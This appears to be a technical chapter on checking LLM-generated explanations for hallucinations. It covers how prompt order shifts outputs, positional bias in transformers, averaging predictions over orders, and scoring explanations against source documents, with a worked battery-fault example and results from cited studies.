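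On question answering, the hypothesis held better when the samples came from a range of temperatures. The gap between correct and incorrect outputs was larger than with all samples at 0.25, where the outputs varied less. On two of the SQL datasets, the hypothesis held less well for a DeepSeek model fine-tuned on such tasks than for a Code Llama model given only a few examples in its prompt. Xiao and colleagues suggest that wrong outputs may vary less after fine-tuning. If so, a consistency check could miss more of the remaining errors when a company fine-tunes a model on its own fault reports.

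## Why the order of the prompt changes the explanation

A language model can give a different explanation when the prompt lists the same facts in a different order. A check that shuffles the prompt uses this to find doubtful claims, so its designer must first decide whether the original order carried meaning.

### Sequences and sets

Suppose the engineer with the battery log adds four documents to the prompt: the fan's manual, the controller's settings, a maintenance record and a report on an earlier fault. The five documents form a set, because the reason for the shutdown is the same whichever one comes first, so the engineer can shuffle them. The entries inside the maintenance record form a sequence. If they have no dates, they should stay in order, like the lines of a log without times. Moving "replaced the fan" ahead of "fan noisy" would make a sensible repair look like one that failed.

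Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, call a reordering "task-preserving" if it leaves all the information relevant to the prediction unchanged. For example, in a run of independent coin flips, only the numbers of heads and tails matter for predicting the next flip. Chlon and colleagues advise against averaging over orders when the prompt contains a chronology or a chain of reasoning. Retrieved documents can be a borderline case, because a search engine usually ranks them. If the model is told that the best match comes first, shuffling the documents makes that statement false.

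An experiment by Chlon and colleagues shows why a model should not ignore order altogether. Qwen2.5-7B needed the same position information for sequences that made its predictions unstable on sets. The researchers kept the model's text and weights fixed and restarted the tokens' position numbers at each example in the prompt. In a task where the examples formed a set, the variance of the predictions across orders fell about 21-fold, and the prediction loss rose only from 0.616 to 0.636. In a task where the first example had a special meaning, the loss rose from 0.124 to 0.660.

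Models also react to order when it shouldn't matter. In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini who was smarter, a son who builds a Lego castle from instructions or a daughter who designs a garden to go with it. The model chose whichever child was listed as option (a). They tried each order only once, so this could be chance, but they also ran larger tests. When they shuffled the passages in a task that asked for the one most relevant to a query, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell from 0.49 to 0.45 for GPT-4o and from 0.48 to 0.43 for GPT-4o mini. Adding solved examples to the prompt did not remove the effect. In a task that asked which of two answers people would prefer, shuffling lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 0.56 to 0.51 without examples and from 0.55 to 0.48 with them.

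These small drops in average accuracy can understate how many answers change. If shuffling turns ten right answers wrong and eight wrong answers right, accuracy falls by only two answers, but a consistency check counts all 18 changes.

### The causal mask

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, networks that process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's representation by taking a weighted average over tokens in the text. The *causal mask* restricts this average to the token itself and those before it. The model's representation of the fan's manual can therefore depend on the battery log only if the log comes first.

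The mask also gives early tokens an advantage that grows with depth. If three tokens each spread their attention evenly over themselves and any earlier tokens, the third token's representation after one layer is an equal mixture of all three. The second layer averages again, but the second token's representation is now half made up of the first token, so the first token's share of the third token's representation rises to 61%, while the second's falls to 28% and the third's to 11%. A third layer raises the first token's share to 79%.

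Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove a general version of this for networks that consist only of attention. If the network's weights stay within certain bounds, the share of the token at position j > 1 after t layers is at most

C(1 − (j − 1)ε)^t,

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. As layers are added, every share except the first token's shrinks towards zero, whatever the tokens mean. The proof depends on the fact that attention weights can be small but never exactly zero, so some of the first token always gets through.

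Researchers trained small attention-only networks to look up a label in a list of eight labelled items, with the right item equally likely to be in any position. They then placed identical items at two positions and switched which of the two had the correct label. The networks favoured the earlier position, and deeper networks did so more strongly.

### Positional encoding and the middle of the prompt

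Most transformers also receive explicit information about where each token is. One method, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from the attention score in proportion to the distance between two tokens. Another, RoPE, rotates the representations by an angle that depends on position, so that the score depends on distance. Wu and colleagues show that both can favour recent tokens within a layer, though RoPE does so much more weakly. With an ALiBi penalty of m per token, the influence of a token x places back is roughly proportional to

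(t + x choose x) · e^(−mx).

The first factor is the number of routes through the layers, which gives distant tokens more weight, and the second is the penalty for distance. The product peaks at about x = t / (e^m − 1). At a depth of 32, the most influential token is about 49 places back when m = 0.5 and about 19 places back when m = 1.

Taken to its limit, the attention-only theory predicts that the first token eventually crowds out everything else, which does not happen in real models. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, trace the mismatch to *residual connections*, which add each layer's input back to its output. They model a layer as

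R = (1 − λ)I + λA,

where A holds the attention weights, I leaves every token as it was, and λ is the weight of the attention part. In the three-token example with λ = 0.5, the shares after two layers are 32%, 24% and 44%. The first and last tokens now have more influence than the one between them. This resembles a pattern that researchers call "lost in the middle", in which models make poor use of information halfway through a long prompt.

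Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated λ for each layer of pretrained models with between 3 and 176 billion parameters. They then compared the predicted influence of each position with its measured influence, which is how strongly the probability of the next token responded to small changes in the input at that position. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between the two profiles was 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match. It was 0.62 when they left out the residual connections and 0.60 when they fixed λ at one half. They did not test whether models answer questions worse when the key fact is in a low-influence position.

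### Where the accounts compete

Researchers disagree about whether order sensitivity comes from the attention mask or the positional encoding. Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on coin-flip sequences, varying only the positional encoding. Without any encoding, the variance of the predictions across orders was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is zero within rounding error. With any of four common encodings, it was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. They conclude that order sensitivity comes from the encoding and not from the architecture.

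That conclusion goes too far, because the networks made their predictions through a pooled readout designed to ignore order when there is no positional encoding. The near-zero variance confirms that this design works, but it does not show how the causal mask affects an ordinary language model. Wu and colleagues tested a causal mask without positional encoding in two-layer networks, trained on data where the answer was always in the first or last position. The networks learned to favour the first position but not the last, so the mask alone was enough to create a bias towards the beginning.

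The experiment with the position numbers in Qwen2.5-7B is better evidence that the encoding causes the order effect, because most of the variance disappeared even though the causal mask stayed in place. The mask may explain the roughly 5% that remained. But the experiment tested only one model on one simple task, and the relative contributions of the encoding and the mask could be different for a prompt full of documents.

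The accounts also differ on what causes the dip in the middle. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, it appeared only when the training data favoured both ends of the list, which suggests that the data cause it. Herasimchyk and colleagues derive it from the architecture, and their prediction for the ALiBi models uses no information about the text's content. Both could be right. The values of λ come from trained models, so training may have shaped the residual balance that produces the dip. Under either account, a check that uses only a few shuffles could miss much of the effect if they all leave the key document near the middle.

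### The first sentence commits the rest

A model generates each sentence from the prompt and the sentences it has already written. If an explanation opens with "The battery overheated", the sentences that follow will usually support that claim. A small effect of prompt order can therefore lead to a large difference between explanations. Suppose that under one order of the documents the model gives "overheated" a probability of 0.52 as the opening claim and "overvoltage" 0.48, and that another order reverses the two. At temperature 0 the engineer gets two different explanations, although each probability has changed by only 0.04.

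Xie (2024), in *Order Matters in Hallucination*, changed the order of the reply instead of the order of the facts. Xie began from the observation that several models at the time said 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and then defended the mistake. Xie gave four models the same multiple-choice questions under two prompts. One asked for the answer in the first sentence and the reasoning after it, and the other asked for the reasoning first.

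The two answers matched on 66% to 90% of the questions, depending on the model and the dataset. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, because Xie compared only one response to each prompt. Neither prompt was always more accurate. On the MMLU exam questions, Llama 3.1 70B scored 76.4% with the answer first and 82.1% with the reasoning first. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it scored 69.0% with the answer first and 65.6% with the reasoning first.

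Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses to two questions show how each order can fail. Asked whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize, the model first answered "no" and then had to discount Wole Soyinka's literature prize by distinguishing the country from its citizens. With the reasoning first, it mentioned Soyinka before answering "yes". Asked when to watch out for vampires, it correctly said that they aren't real when it answered first. With the reasoning first, it went through vampire folklore and concluded that one should watch out at night.

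Xie then showed each model both of its responses and asked it to review them. When the two had disagreed, the final answer was right 39% to 62% of the time, usually more often than with the better of the two prompts. But when a plain prompt, the answer-first prompt and the reasoning-first prompt had all led to the same wrong answer, the model almost always kept it after the review. These models date from 2024. Newer ones that reason at length before replying probably make the 9.11 mistake less often, but they still write from left to right, so an early error in their reasoning can have the same effect.

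### Five documents in 120 orders

*Stable-RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains the most thorough test of document order. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for documents on a question and puts them into the prompt. The researchers gave models questions with five retrieved Wikipedia passages, which can be arranged in 5! = 120 ways. The temperature was 0.01, so chance played almost no part in the differences between outputs.

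One experiment fixed the position of the passage containing the answer and rearranged the other four. When the key passage came first, reordering the rest led Llama 3 8B to a hallucinated (here, wrong) answer in 50.8% of cases. The figure was 71.4% when the key passage came second, and between 82% and 86% when it was in any of the last three positions. Putting the best evidence first therefore helps, but errors remain common, and it requires knowing which passage is best. The whole prompt was under a thousand tokens, so the problem is not limited to long documents.

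Zhang and colleagues also looked at the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that represent a token inside each layer. They took the state of the last token before the response under each of the 120 orders. States that led to different answers were mixed together in the early layers, began to separate in the middle layers, and formed clearer groups in the later ones. To measure this, the researchers grouped the states and checked whether the others in each group led to the same answer as the most central one. For Llama 3 8B, the F1 score of this match rose from 69.3% at layer 8 to 83.9% at layer 32, the last.

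The evidence that the groups are different paths of reasoning is weaker than the evidence that they are separate, because the final state before the response directly determines the first token of the answer. This state has to differ when the answers do. The earlier separation is more informative, but it shows where the paths divide, not why a particular prompt order leads the model to take one of them.

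Stable-RAG, their training method, makes use of the groups. It decodes one answer per group instead of 120 answers, and compares these with the known correct answer to build pairs of a preferred and a rejected response:

| Result over the orders | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | Left out of training | Left out of training |
| Some correct | Most frequent correct answer | Most frequent wrong answer |
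| All wrong, answer in the passages | Correct answer | "I don't know" |
| All wrong, answer not in the passages | "I don't know" | Most frequent wrong answer |

The model then learns from these pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Across three question-answering datasets and two search methods, the share of responses containing the correct answer rose from 45.7% to 52.3% for Llama 3 8B and from 48.1% to 50.3% for Qwen3 8B.

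Only part of this gain comes from handling order. Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama with ordinary DPO, which used correct and incorrect answers but did not compare orders. That model averaged 50.3% over the same six settings, so about 4.6 points of the 6.7-point gain came with ordinary preference training and about two with handling order. Ordinary DPO did better in one of the six settings.

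Training reduced order sensitivity but did not remove it. When the key passage came first, reordering the other passages produced a wrong answer in 28.3% of cases after training, down from 50.8%. When the key passage came last, the rate fell only from 84.4% to 73.0%.

### Training for stability can make errors stable

A simpler remedy is to fine-tune a model on several shuffled copies of each training question, all with the same correct answer. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Order Fairness*, with eight orders per question on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. They measured accuracy, *consistency rate* and *overconfidence rate*. The consistency rate is the share of the eight orders that produce a question's most common answer, averaged over questions. The overconfidence rate is the same share for the most common wrong answer, so it rises when a model repeats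 an error across orders.

The table below gives the results for Llama 3.2 3B on SearchQA, where each prompt had five documents, only one of them relevant. DGAO (Dual Group Advantage Optimization) is the alternative that Chu and colleagues propose.

| Training | Accuracy | Consistency rate | Overconfidence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.7% | 81.2% | 25.9% |
| Fine-tuning on shuffled copies | 56.3% | 86.5% | 33.5% |
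| DGAO | 62.5% | 84.7% | 25.4% |

Fine-tuning on shuffled copies produced the most consistent but least accurate model. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it lowered accuracy in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset and raised consistency in 12. The exception for accuracy was Qwen 2.5 3B on SearchQA, which improved slightly. Llama lost both accuracy and consistency on another set of document questions.

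DGAO uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A correct answer earns a reward R of 1 and a wrong one 0. If G is the mean reward over the eight orders of a question and b is the mean over all questions in the batch, the training signal for an answer is

α(G − b) + (1 − α)(R − G),

which the method then rescales across the batch. Chu and colleagues present the first term as a reward for stability and the second as a reward for accuracy. In their experiments, however, α was 0.5. At that value G cancels out and the signal becomes (R − b)/2. A wrong answer receives the same penalty whether the model gives it under one order or all eight. What the method appears to do is reward correctness under every order, with stability as a by-product.

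This probably explains why it avoids consistent errors. It improved accuracy in all 15 combinations and consistency in all but one. Accuracy rose by as much as 3.8 points on SearchQA, but by about one point or less on mathematics.

DGAO and Stable-RAG use different models, tests and baselines, so their gains are not directly comparable. Stable-RAG tries every order of five documents, which quickly becomes impractical with more documents (ten have over 3.6 million orders), whereas DGAO samples eight orders. More importantly, both methods use questions with known answers to train the model to answer correctly, but no such answer is available when checking the consistency of a new explanation.

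### Averaging over orders

Someone who can't retrain the model can instead run it under several orders and average its predictions. Chlon and colleagues work out exactly what this gains. Let b be the ideal prediction, which does not depend on order, let q_g be the model's prediction under order g, and let q̄ be the average of the q_g. Then

mean of KL(b‖q_g) = KL(b‖q̄) + J, with J ≥ 0.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from predicting with q when b is right. The left side is the expected extra loss from using one order picked at random. The first term on the right is the extra loss that remains after averaging, and J is the extra loss that averaging removes. J can't be negative, because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms.

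In the battery case, suppose the model chooses from a fixed list of causes and the correct one is overheating. It gives overheating a probability of 0.9 for half of the document orders and 0.4 for the rest. The log loss is −log₂ of the probability the model gives to the correct cause.

| | Probability of the correct cause | Log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable order | 0.90 | 0.1520 |
| Unfavourable order | 0.40 | 1.3219 |
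| Mean loss of a single order | – | 0.7370 |
| Averaged prediction | 0.65 | 0.6215 |

Averaging the predictions across orders reduces the expected log loss by 0.7370 − 0.6215 = 0.1155 bits. If the list has only two causes, the model picks the wrong one under half the orders, but the averaged prediction gives the right one a probability of 0.65. The averaged prediction is still worse than the one from the favourable order, but nobody could have identified that order in advance.

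Averaging over orders can lower log loss without improving the answer. Suppose the two probabilities were 0.1 and 0.3. The mean loss of a single order would be 2.529 bits and the loss of the averaged probability would be 2.322 bits, so averaging would save 0.208 bits, nearly twice as much as before. But with two causes on the list, the model would choose the wrong one under every order, and averaging would not correct it.

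Chlon and colleagues found a similar result on real questions. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on 1,200 MMLU questions, each with 16 orders of the solved examples in the prompt. Averaging the predictions across orders lowered the log loss by a small but statistically clear amount, from 0.7235 to 0.7212 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but accuracy barely changed, from 69.9% to 70.1%. Of the 359 questions that the averaged prediction got wrong, 319 were wrong under every order. The reduction in loss was larger when they reordered passages of evidence, at 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.010 for Llama 3.1 8B. An engineer would have to measure whether averaging is worth the extra runs for a given model.

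Explanations can't be averaged the way probabilities can. To apply the method to an explanation, the engineer could take one claim at a time, such as "the battery overheated before the relay opened", ask the model how probable it is under each order, and average the probabilities. Where a service doesn't provide probabilities, the share of orders under which the model makes the claim is a rough substitute.

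### What disagreement across orders reveals

If a model attributes a fault to heat under one order of the documents and to overvoltage under another, the documents' content can't have caused the difference, since it didn't change. As with rewordings, the engineer can take several samples for each order to separate the effect of order from chance. If the two explanations contradict each other, at least one is false, and the engineer has found an unstable error without knowing the right answer.

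The disagreement is also relevant to whether an explanation is faithful, meaning it accurately describes how the model reached its conclusion. If the model would have blamed something else had the manual come first in the prompt, an explanation that cites only the cell's temperature leaves out the influence of the order, even if heat was the true cause.

But disagreement doesn't show which version to believe, and counting votes can mislead. Suppose a model uses the log only when it comes first among the five documents, which happens in 24 of the 120 orders. If the model blames overvoltage in the other 96, overvoltage gets 80% of the votes. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that real models have a similar bias, since they made more errors when the key passage came later.

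Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, and another result from Chlon and colleagues makes the asymmetry precise. Let TV be the total variation distance between two predictions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. For two orders g and h drawn independently, with the loss measured in nats,

mean of TV(q_g, q_h)² ≤ 2 × mean of KL(b‖q_g).

Large differences between orders therefore guarantee a minimum amount of error, but large errors can also occur without any differences. If the model gives overvoltage as the cause with a probability of 0.99 under every order, the left side of the inequality is zero, but the error on the right can still be arbitrarily large.

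Shuffling can only expose errors that depend on the order of the prompt. A false reading in the log is false wherever the log appears, and a model that has learned a wrong rule about relays can apply it under every order. After Chu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B on shuffled copies of Chinese mathematics problems, its consistency rate was 83.2% but its accuracy was 18.8%.

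## Comparing explanations with the source and choosing one

Comparing explanations with the log can reveal a misreading they all share and can help the engineer choose which explanation to use. How well the comparison works depends on which text counts as the source, how the check divides that text, and how it scores the match.

### Preparing the source

Of the engineer's five documents, the log records this shutdown, but one report describes an earlier fault. If that fault was an overvoltage, the report probably contains a sentence that closely matches the invented overvoltage in E4. A check that accepts a match anywhere in the documents would then count the claim as supported. To prevent this, the engineer can label each passage with its device, date and incident, and accept only passages about this shutdown as support for claims about what happened. The fan's manual can still support general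 claims, such as that the fan cools the cells.

Short passages make evidence easier to find, but splitting the source can separate facts that belong together. The log shows that the relay opened after the fan stopped, but the two times are on separate lines, so checking one line at a time won't reveal that E2 reverses the order. Overlapping passages of several lines avoid this problem, and a log of four entries can stay whole. The undated maintenance record should also stay whole because its order matters.

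The explanation also needs to be split into claims. In *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations*, Galitsky (2026) splits complex sentences at causal and temporal connectives, replaces pronouns with what they refer to where possible, and stores the claims so that later runs check the same list. Splitting at "because" leaves two facts and can lose the causal link between them, so the link should be a separate claim.

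Structured data is already divided into units. In *Towards LLM-Generated Explanations for Component-Based Knowledge Graph Question Answering Systems*, Schiese, Perevalov and Both (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explain what each component of a question-answering system had done, using the records it produced. A preliminary study showed that the models misused the records to varying degrees, so the researchers rated the explanation of each record separately and averaged the ratings.

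When a question comes without documents, the check must first search for some, and if the search misses the relevant ones, a true claim can look like a hallucination. Galitsky describes a method that turns each claim into a question and answers it twice, once from the source and once from the explanation. The source supports the claim if the answers match and contradicts it if they conflict. If only the explanation provides an answer, the claim is unsupported but may still be true, so the check should report it as "not found" rather than "false".

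### How the form of the information changes the hallucination rate

How someone prepares the source also affects what the model writes. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had language models explain the actions of simulated agents. In one task, an engineer cleared rubble and a medic rescued victims in a grid of 20 rooms. The researchers had programmed the agents' behaviour, so they knew the real reason for each action.

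They gave GPT-4 one of three kinds of information. The first was a decision path. They trained a decision tree to imitate the agent and listed the rules the tree applied in the current situation, such as whether a nearby room was unexplored. The second was a list of example situations with the action the agent took in each. The third was only a description of the task and the agent's current observation.

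*Understanding Your Agent* (2023), an earlier paper on the same experiments, reports the percentage of explanations that contained hallucinations, counting both false facts and faulty reasoning. With the decision path, the rate was 0% to 15%, depending on the agent's behaviour and situation. With no information about the behaviour, it was 12% to 60%. When the agents followed a fixed route and ignored the victims, the rate was 5% with the path, 57% with the list of examples and 30% with neither. Giving GPT-4 the examples could therefore lead to more hallucinations than leaving them out. The researchers think GPT-4 guessed more cautiously when it had no information, which reduced hallucinations but also made its explanations less accurate.

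In a first trial with 30 explanations, reported in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), the list also led to more factual errors than no information did. Only five examples fitted into the prompt. Current models accept far longer prompts, so a fuller list might do better.

The decision path also corrected a mistaken assumption. In some situations, an exploring agent took the same action as one going to clear rubble or rescue someone. For exploring agents in these situations, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 90% of cases when given the path. When given the list or no information, it assumed that the agents were there to rescue, and so never identified the strategy. More explanations sampled from the same prompt would probably have repeated this assumption. The tree only imitates the agent, though, so an explanation can match the path and still misdescribe how the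 agent made its decision.

Zhang and colleagues asked 29 participants to mark hallucinations and found no significant relationship between the marks and the actual hallucinations. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people who use an automatic check shouldn't rely on readers to catch the errors it misses.

### Scoring an explanation against its source

Let e be the embedding of an explanation, r_i the embedding of its sentence i, s the embedding of the whole source, and s_j the embedding of passage j. Three scores use only cosine similarity:

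Whole text = cos(e, s)

Best-matching passage = max over j of cos(e, s_j)

Worst-supported sentence = min over i of [max over j of cos(r_i, s_j)]

The whole-text score is the simplest, but a short, correct explanation may score poorly against a long source that covers much else. Scoring against the best-matching passage avoids this, but an explanation that combines the log with the manual may match neither well. For the third score, the engineer matches each sentence to its closest passage and takes the lowest similarity, so one sentence unlike anything in the source is enough to lower the score. E4 is a single sentence, so the engineer would have to split it into clauses first. Even then, "the voltage went over its limit" may get a high cosine with "Voltage stayed within limits" because the wording is similar.

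An entailment model can distinguish those two statements. If an explanation makes n claims, its claim score is

Supported share = (number of claims that the source implies) / n.

This score ignores omissions. "The controller opened the relay" makes one claim, which the log supports, so it scores 1/1 despite explaining nothing. To detect omissions, the engineer can list the facts that a good explanation needs and count how many the model's explanation implies. If the list contains the fan, the heat and the relay, this explanation covers one of the three. But whoever writes the list must already know roughly what the answer should contain.

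Checking claims can also miss bad reasoning from correct facts. Galitsky describes a patient with inflammation in both elbows, high uric acid and a history of gout. ChatGPT restated these details correctly but concluded that immune arthritis was more likely than gout, because it treated the symmetry as decisive. Every claim about the patient would pass the check, since the error is in the unstated assumption that symmetry makes gout unlikely. Only a medical source could show that this assumption is wrong.

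### Comparing knowledge graphs

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *KEA Explain*, compare a text with its source as two *knowledge graphs*, which represent facts as links between things. A language model turns each text into triples such as (controller, opened, relay). For each triple c from the text being checked, the method keeps the source triple t with the most similar embedding:

t*(c) = argmax over t of cos(t, c)

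It then gives labels with similar embeddings the same name and compares the graphs with a *Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel*. This procedure counts the labels in each graph, extends each label with those of its neighbours, and counts again, for five rounds. If φ(G) is the list of all the counts for graph G, the similarity is

k(G, G′) = φ(G) · φ(G′),

scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

A simplified version of the battery log is a chain of three events: fan stopped → cell hot → relay opened. E2 has relay opened → fan stopped → cell hot. All three starting labels match. In each of five rounds, the kernel then adds to each event's label the label of the event that follows it. After the first round, only "fan stopped, followed by cell hot" matches, and after later rounds nothing does. Each graph has 18 labels, three at the start and three from each round. Four of them match, so the scaled similarity is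 4/18 = 0.22. A graph of E1 would score 1. The kernel can therefore detect the wrong order, as long as the language model included the order in the graph.

Whether it flags E2 depends on the threshold. Haskins and Adams used 0.15 for SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries, and 0.5 for QAGS-C, another set of summaries. E2 would pass at the first threshold but be flagged at the second. They chose these thresholds to give the best results on the same benchmarks, so the method may perform worse on new texts.

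They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated texts that the method flags and the share of sound texts that it accepts. It was 0.761 on SummEval and 0.711 on QAGS-C, compared with 0.792 and 0.781 for the best competing method. Only 28% of the summaries that the method flagged on SummEval were hallucinated. However, it can show a reviewer where a summary conflicts with its article. In one case, a summary said that the cricketer Ben Stokes had broken his neck, whereas the article reported a broken wrist.

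A third test used biographies written by GPT-3, with facts from Wikidata and Wikipedia as the source. The method's F1 score was 0.841, slightly below the 0.844 that flagging every sentence would have scored, because 73% of the sentences contained hallucinations. Its balanced accuracy was only 0.523, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 94% of the hallucination-free sentences. Haskins and Adams suspect that their searches often failed to find specialised facts in Wikidata.

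The table compares how the scores respond to three kinds of change in an explanation.

| Score | Leaving out a fact | Adding a false claim | Copying the source's words in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-text cosine | May fall a little | May fall a little | Stays high |
| Best-matching passage | May barely change | May barely change | Stays high |
| Worst-supported sentence | Usually no penalty | Falls if the claim resembles no passage | Stays high if each clause matches a passage |
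| Claim-by-claim entailment | No penalty | Falls | Falls if the claims include the order |
| KEA Explain | Little or no penalty | Usually falls | Falls if the graph includes the order |

KEA Explain largely ignores omissions because it discards source triples that match nothing in the explanation.

### Explanation as abduction

A strict source check rejects any claim that goes beyond the source, but explanations often need such claims. The claim that the battery overheated because the fan stopped isn't in the log, but the log supports it once the engineer adds the assumption that the fan cools the cells. Galitsky separates reasonable additions from hallucinations using *abduction*, which means inferring a hypothesis that would explain an observation.

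The method gives each claim c a score relative to the source S:

IG*(c, S) = IG(c, S) + λL(H_c)

IG, or information gain, measures how far the explanation shifts the probabilities away from what the source supports. An entailment model or another language model estimates it. IG is low if the source implies the claim, higher if the source leaves the claim open, and highest if the source contradicts it. H_c is the smallest set of assumptions that would make the claim follow from the source, L is the penalty for those assumptions, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. A high score suggests a hallucination. The method weights claims central to the text more heavily than asides.

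A further step, *counter-abduction*, searches for rival hypotheses. If the explanation is that a bearing seized, a rival might be that someone switched the fan off. The method rejects the original explanation if a rival has a lower total cost.

Galitsky estimates the penalty for an assumption from the number of web pages that mention it. An assumption H that appears on f(H) pages has a penalty of −log₂ f(H) plus a constant, so common ideas have low penalties. This is a problem for one of the paper's own examples, the mistaken belief that walking in cold water causes gout attacks. If many websites repeat the belief, its penalty will be low, and the rival explanation will need an even lower one to be chosen. Galitsky acknowledges that web counts reflect popularity and misinformation as well as plausibility.

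The main tests used four sets of 200 to 300 explanations, drawn from general-knowledge, medical, entailment and multi-step questions. Galitsky inserted errors into 30–40% of the explanations by adding an impossible detail, removing steps from a causal chain, or turning a tendency into a universal rule.

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Abduction with logical rules only | 0.63 |
| Information gain only | 0.71 |
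| Information gain and abduction | 0.80 |
| Information gain, abduction and counter-abduction | 0.86 |

The gains are large, but the inserted errors were the kind the method was designed to find. Replacing the exact costs with "low", "medium" and "high" reduced the F1 of the version without counter-abduction only from 0.80 to 0.78, so the precise web counts seem to matter little.

A comparison with other detectors on mathematics problems was less favourable. The full method scored 0.793 on explanations, compared with 0.770 for a language model acting as a judge and 0.610 for a consistency-based method. But on simple, wrong explanations of correct answers, the errors that Galitsky most wanted to catch, it scored 0.524, about the same as Chain-of-Verification (0.526), in which a model writes and answers its own checking questions. Information gain alone scored 0.292 on these explanations, less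 than half its average on the inserted errors.

### Choosing among the battery explanations

Suppose the engineer wants to use one of the four explanations of the battery shutdown. The table shows each explanation's mean agreement score, calculated from the illustrative cosines, and an illustrative score for its similarity to the source. The mix is the average of the two scores. For the last column, an entailment model checks each explanation's claims about the fan, the heat and when the relay opened, as well as E4's claim about overvoltage.

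| | Source similarity | Mean agreement | Equal mix | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 0.90 | 0.887 | 0.893 | 3/3 |
| E2 | 0.91 | 0.873 | 0.892 | 2/3 |
| E3 | 0.78 | 0.793 | 0.787 | 3/3 |
| E4 | 0.85 | 0.833 | 0.842 | 3/4 |

Choosing the explanation most similar to the source selects E2, which uses the log's words but gets the causal order wrong. Choosing the one closest to all the others selects E1, which is correct, but this rule would probably fail if most of the samples shared an error.

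A weighted mix combines the source similarity S and the mean agreement A:

M = wS + (1 − w)A

With equal weights, E1 beats E2 by less than 0.002. If w rises above 0.57, E2 wins. The four explanations don't show which weight is right, so the engineer would need examples with known errors to set it. E3 is correct but comes last at any weight.

E1 and E3 tie for first under claim checking. Using source similarity to break the tie would favour E1, which repeats the log's wording. Choosing E1 is harmless here, but a reader who doesn't know what the relay does might find E3 more useful.

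### Weighting explanations instead of choosing one

If the explanations lead to a choice between fixed answers, the system can use all of them. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-Aware Soft Ensemble Empowers Large Language Model In-Context Learning*, call their version EASE. A language model reads each explanation e_j and estimates the probability ω_j that it would help to answer the question. The system then chooses the answer y with the largest weighted sum:

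answer = argmax over y of Σ ω_j p(y | question, e_j)

EASE resembles Becker and Soatto's weighted average, but it also shows the scoring model examples of good and bad explanations. The good ones come from people. To get bad ones, EASE has the model answer questions with known answers and keeps explanations that led to wrong answers. This needs no extra labelling, but it treats an explanation as bad because it led to a wrong answer, not because someone found a false claim in it.

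Yu and colleagues sampled nine explanations per question on seven datasets. Average accuracy rose from 69.2% with a majority vote over the answers to 71.9% with EASE for the smaller of two PaLM 2 models, and from 82.2% to 84.4% for the larger. Much of the gain came from using answer probabilities instead of the single answer sampled with each explanation. Without the explanation weights, the two models still reached 71.4% and 83.8%.

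Weighting explanations by a score can be more or less accurate than counting them equally, depending on the scorer. On e-SNLI, a set of entailment questions, a majority vote with the smaller model was right 68.7% of the time. Weighting the votes with the language model's scores raised this to 69.8%, but weighting by word overlap lowered it to 67.7% and weighting with an entailment model lowered it to 64.9%.

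EASE improves the answer but doesn't correct or select the explanation that a reader sees. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) combines the explanations themselves. In Li's system, one language-model agent writes explanations of patterns in data, another uses them to make predictions, and a third revises the instructions when the explanations and predictions don't fit. The final explanation combines several that support similarly good predictions. This makes sense for patterns that can have many causes, such as customers leaving a company. It would suit the battery less well, because combining E1 and E2 would put the relay both first and last.

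### Why the top score is often too high

Choosing the highest score favours explanations that the scorer has overrated. If ten explanations are equally good and the scorer makes a random error on each, the winner is the one with the largest error in its favour. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes the same effect in auctions. When ten bidders compete for an item worth the same to all of them, a bidder who estimates its value perfectly wins only if the other nine all underestimate it, which happens about once in 500 auctions.

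If the explanations differ in quality, the winner's score reflects both quality and luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average overstatement when scores are normally distributed and the scorer's errors are independent:

overstatement = (1 − h²)σκ_N

Here σ is the spread of the scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality, and κ_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. κ_N is 1.54 for ten samples and 2.51 for 100. If σ is 0.05 and h² is 0.4, the winner's score is too high by 0.046 with ten samples and by 0.075 with 100. The winner is still better than an average sample, by 0.031 with ten samples and by 0.050 with 100.

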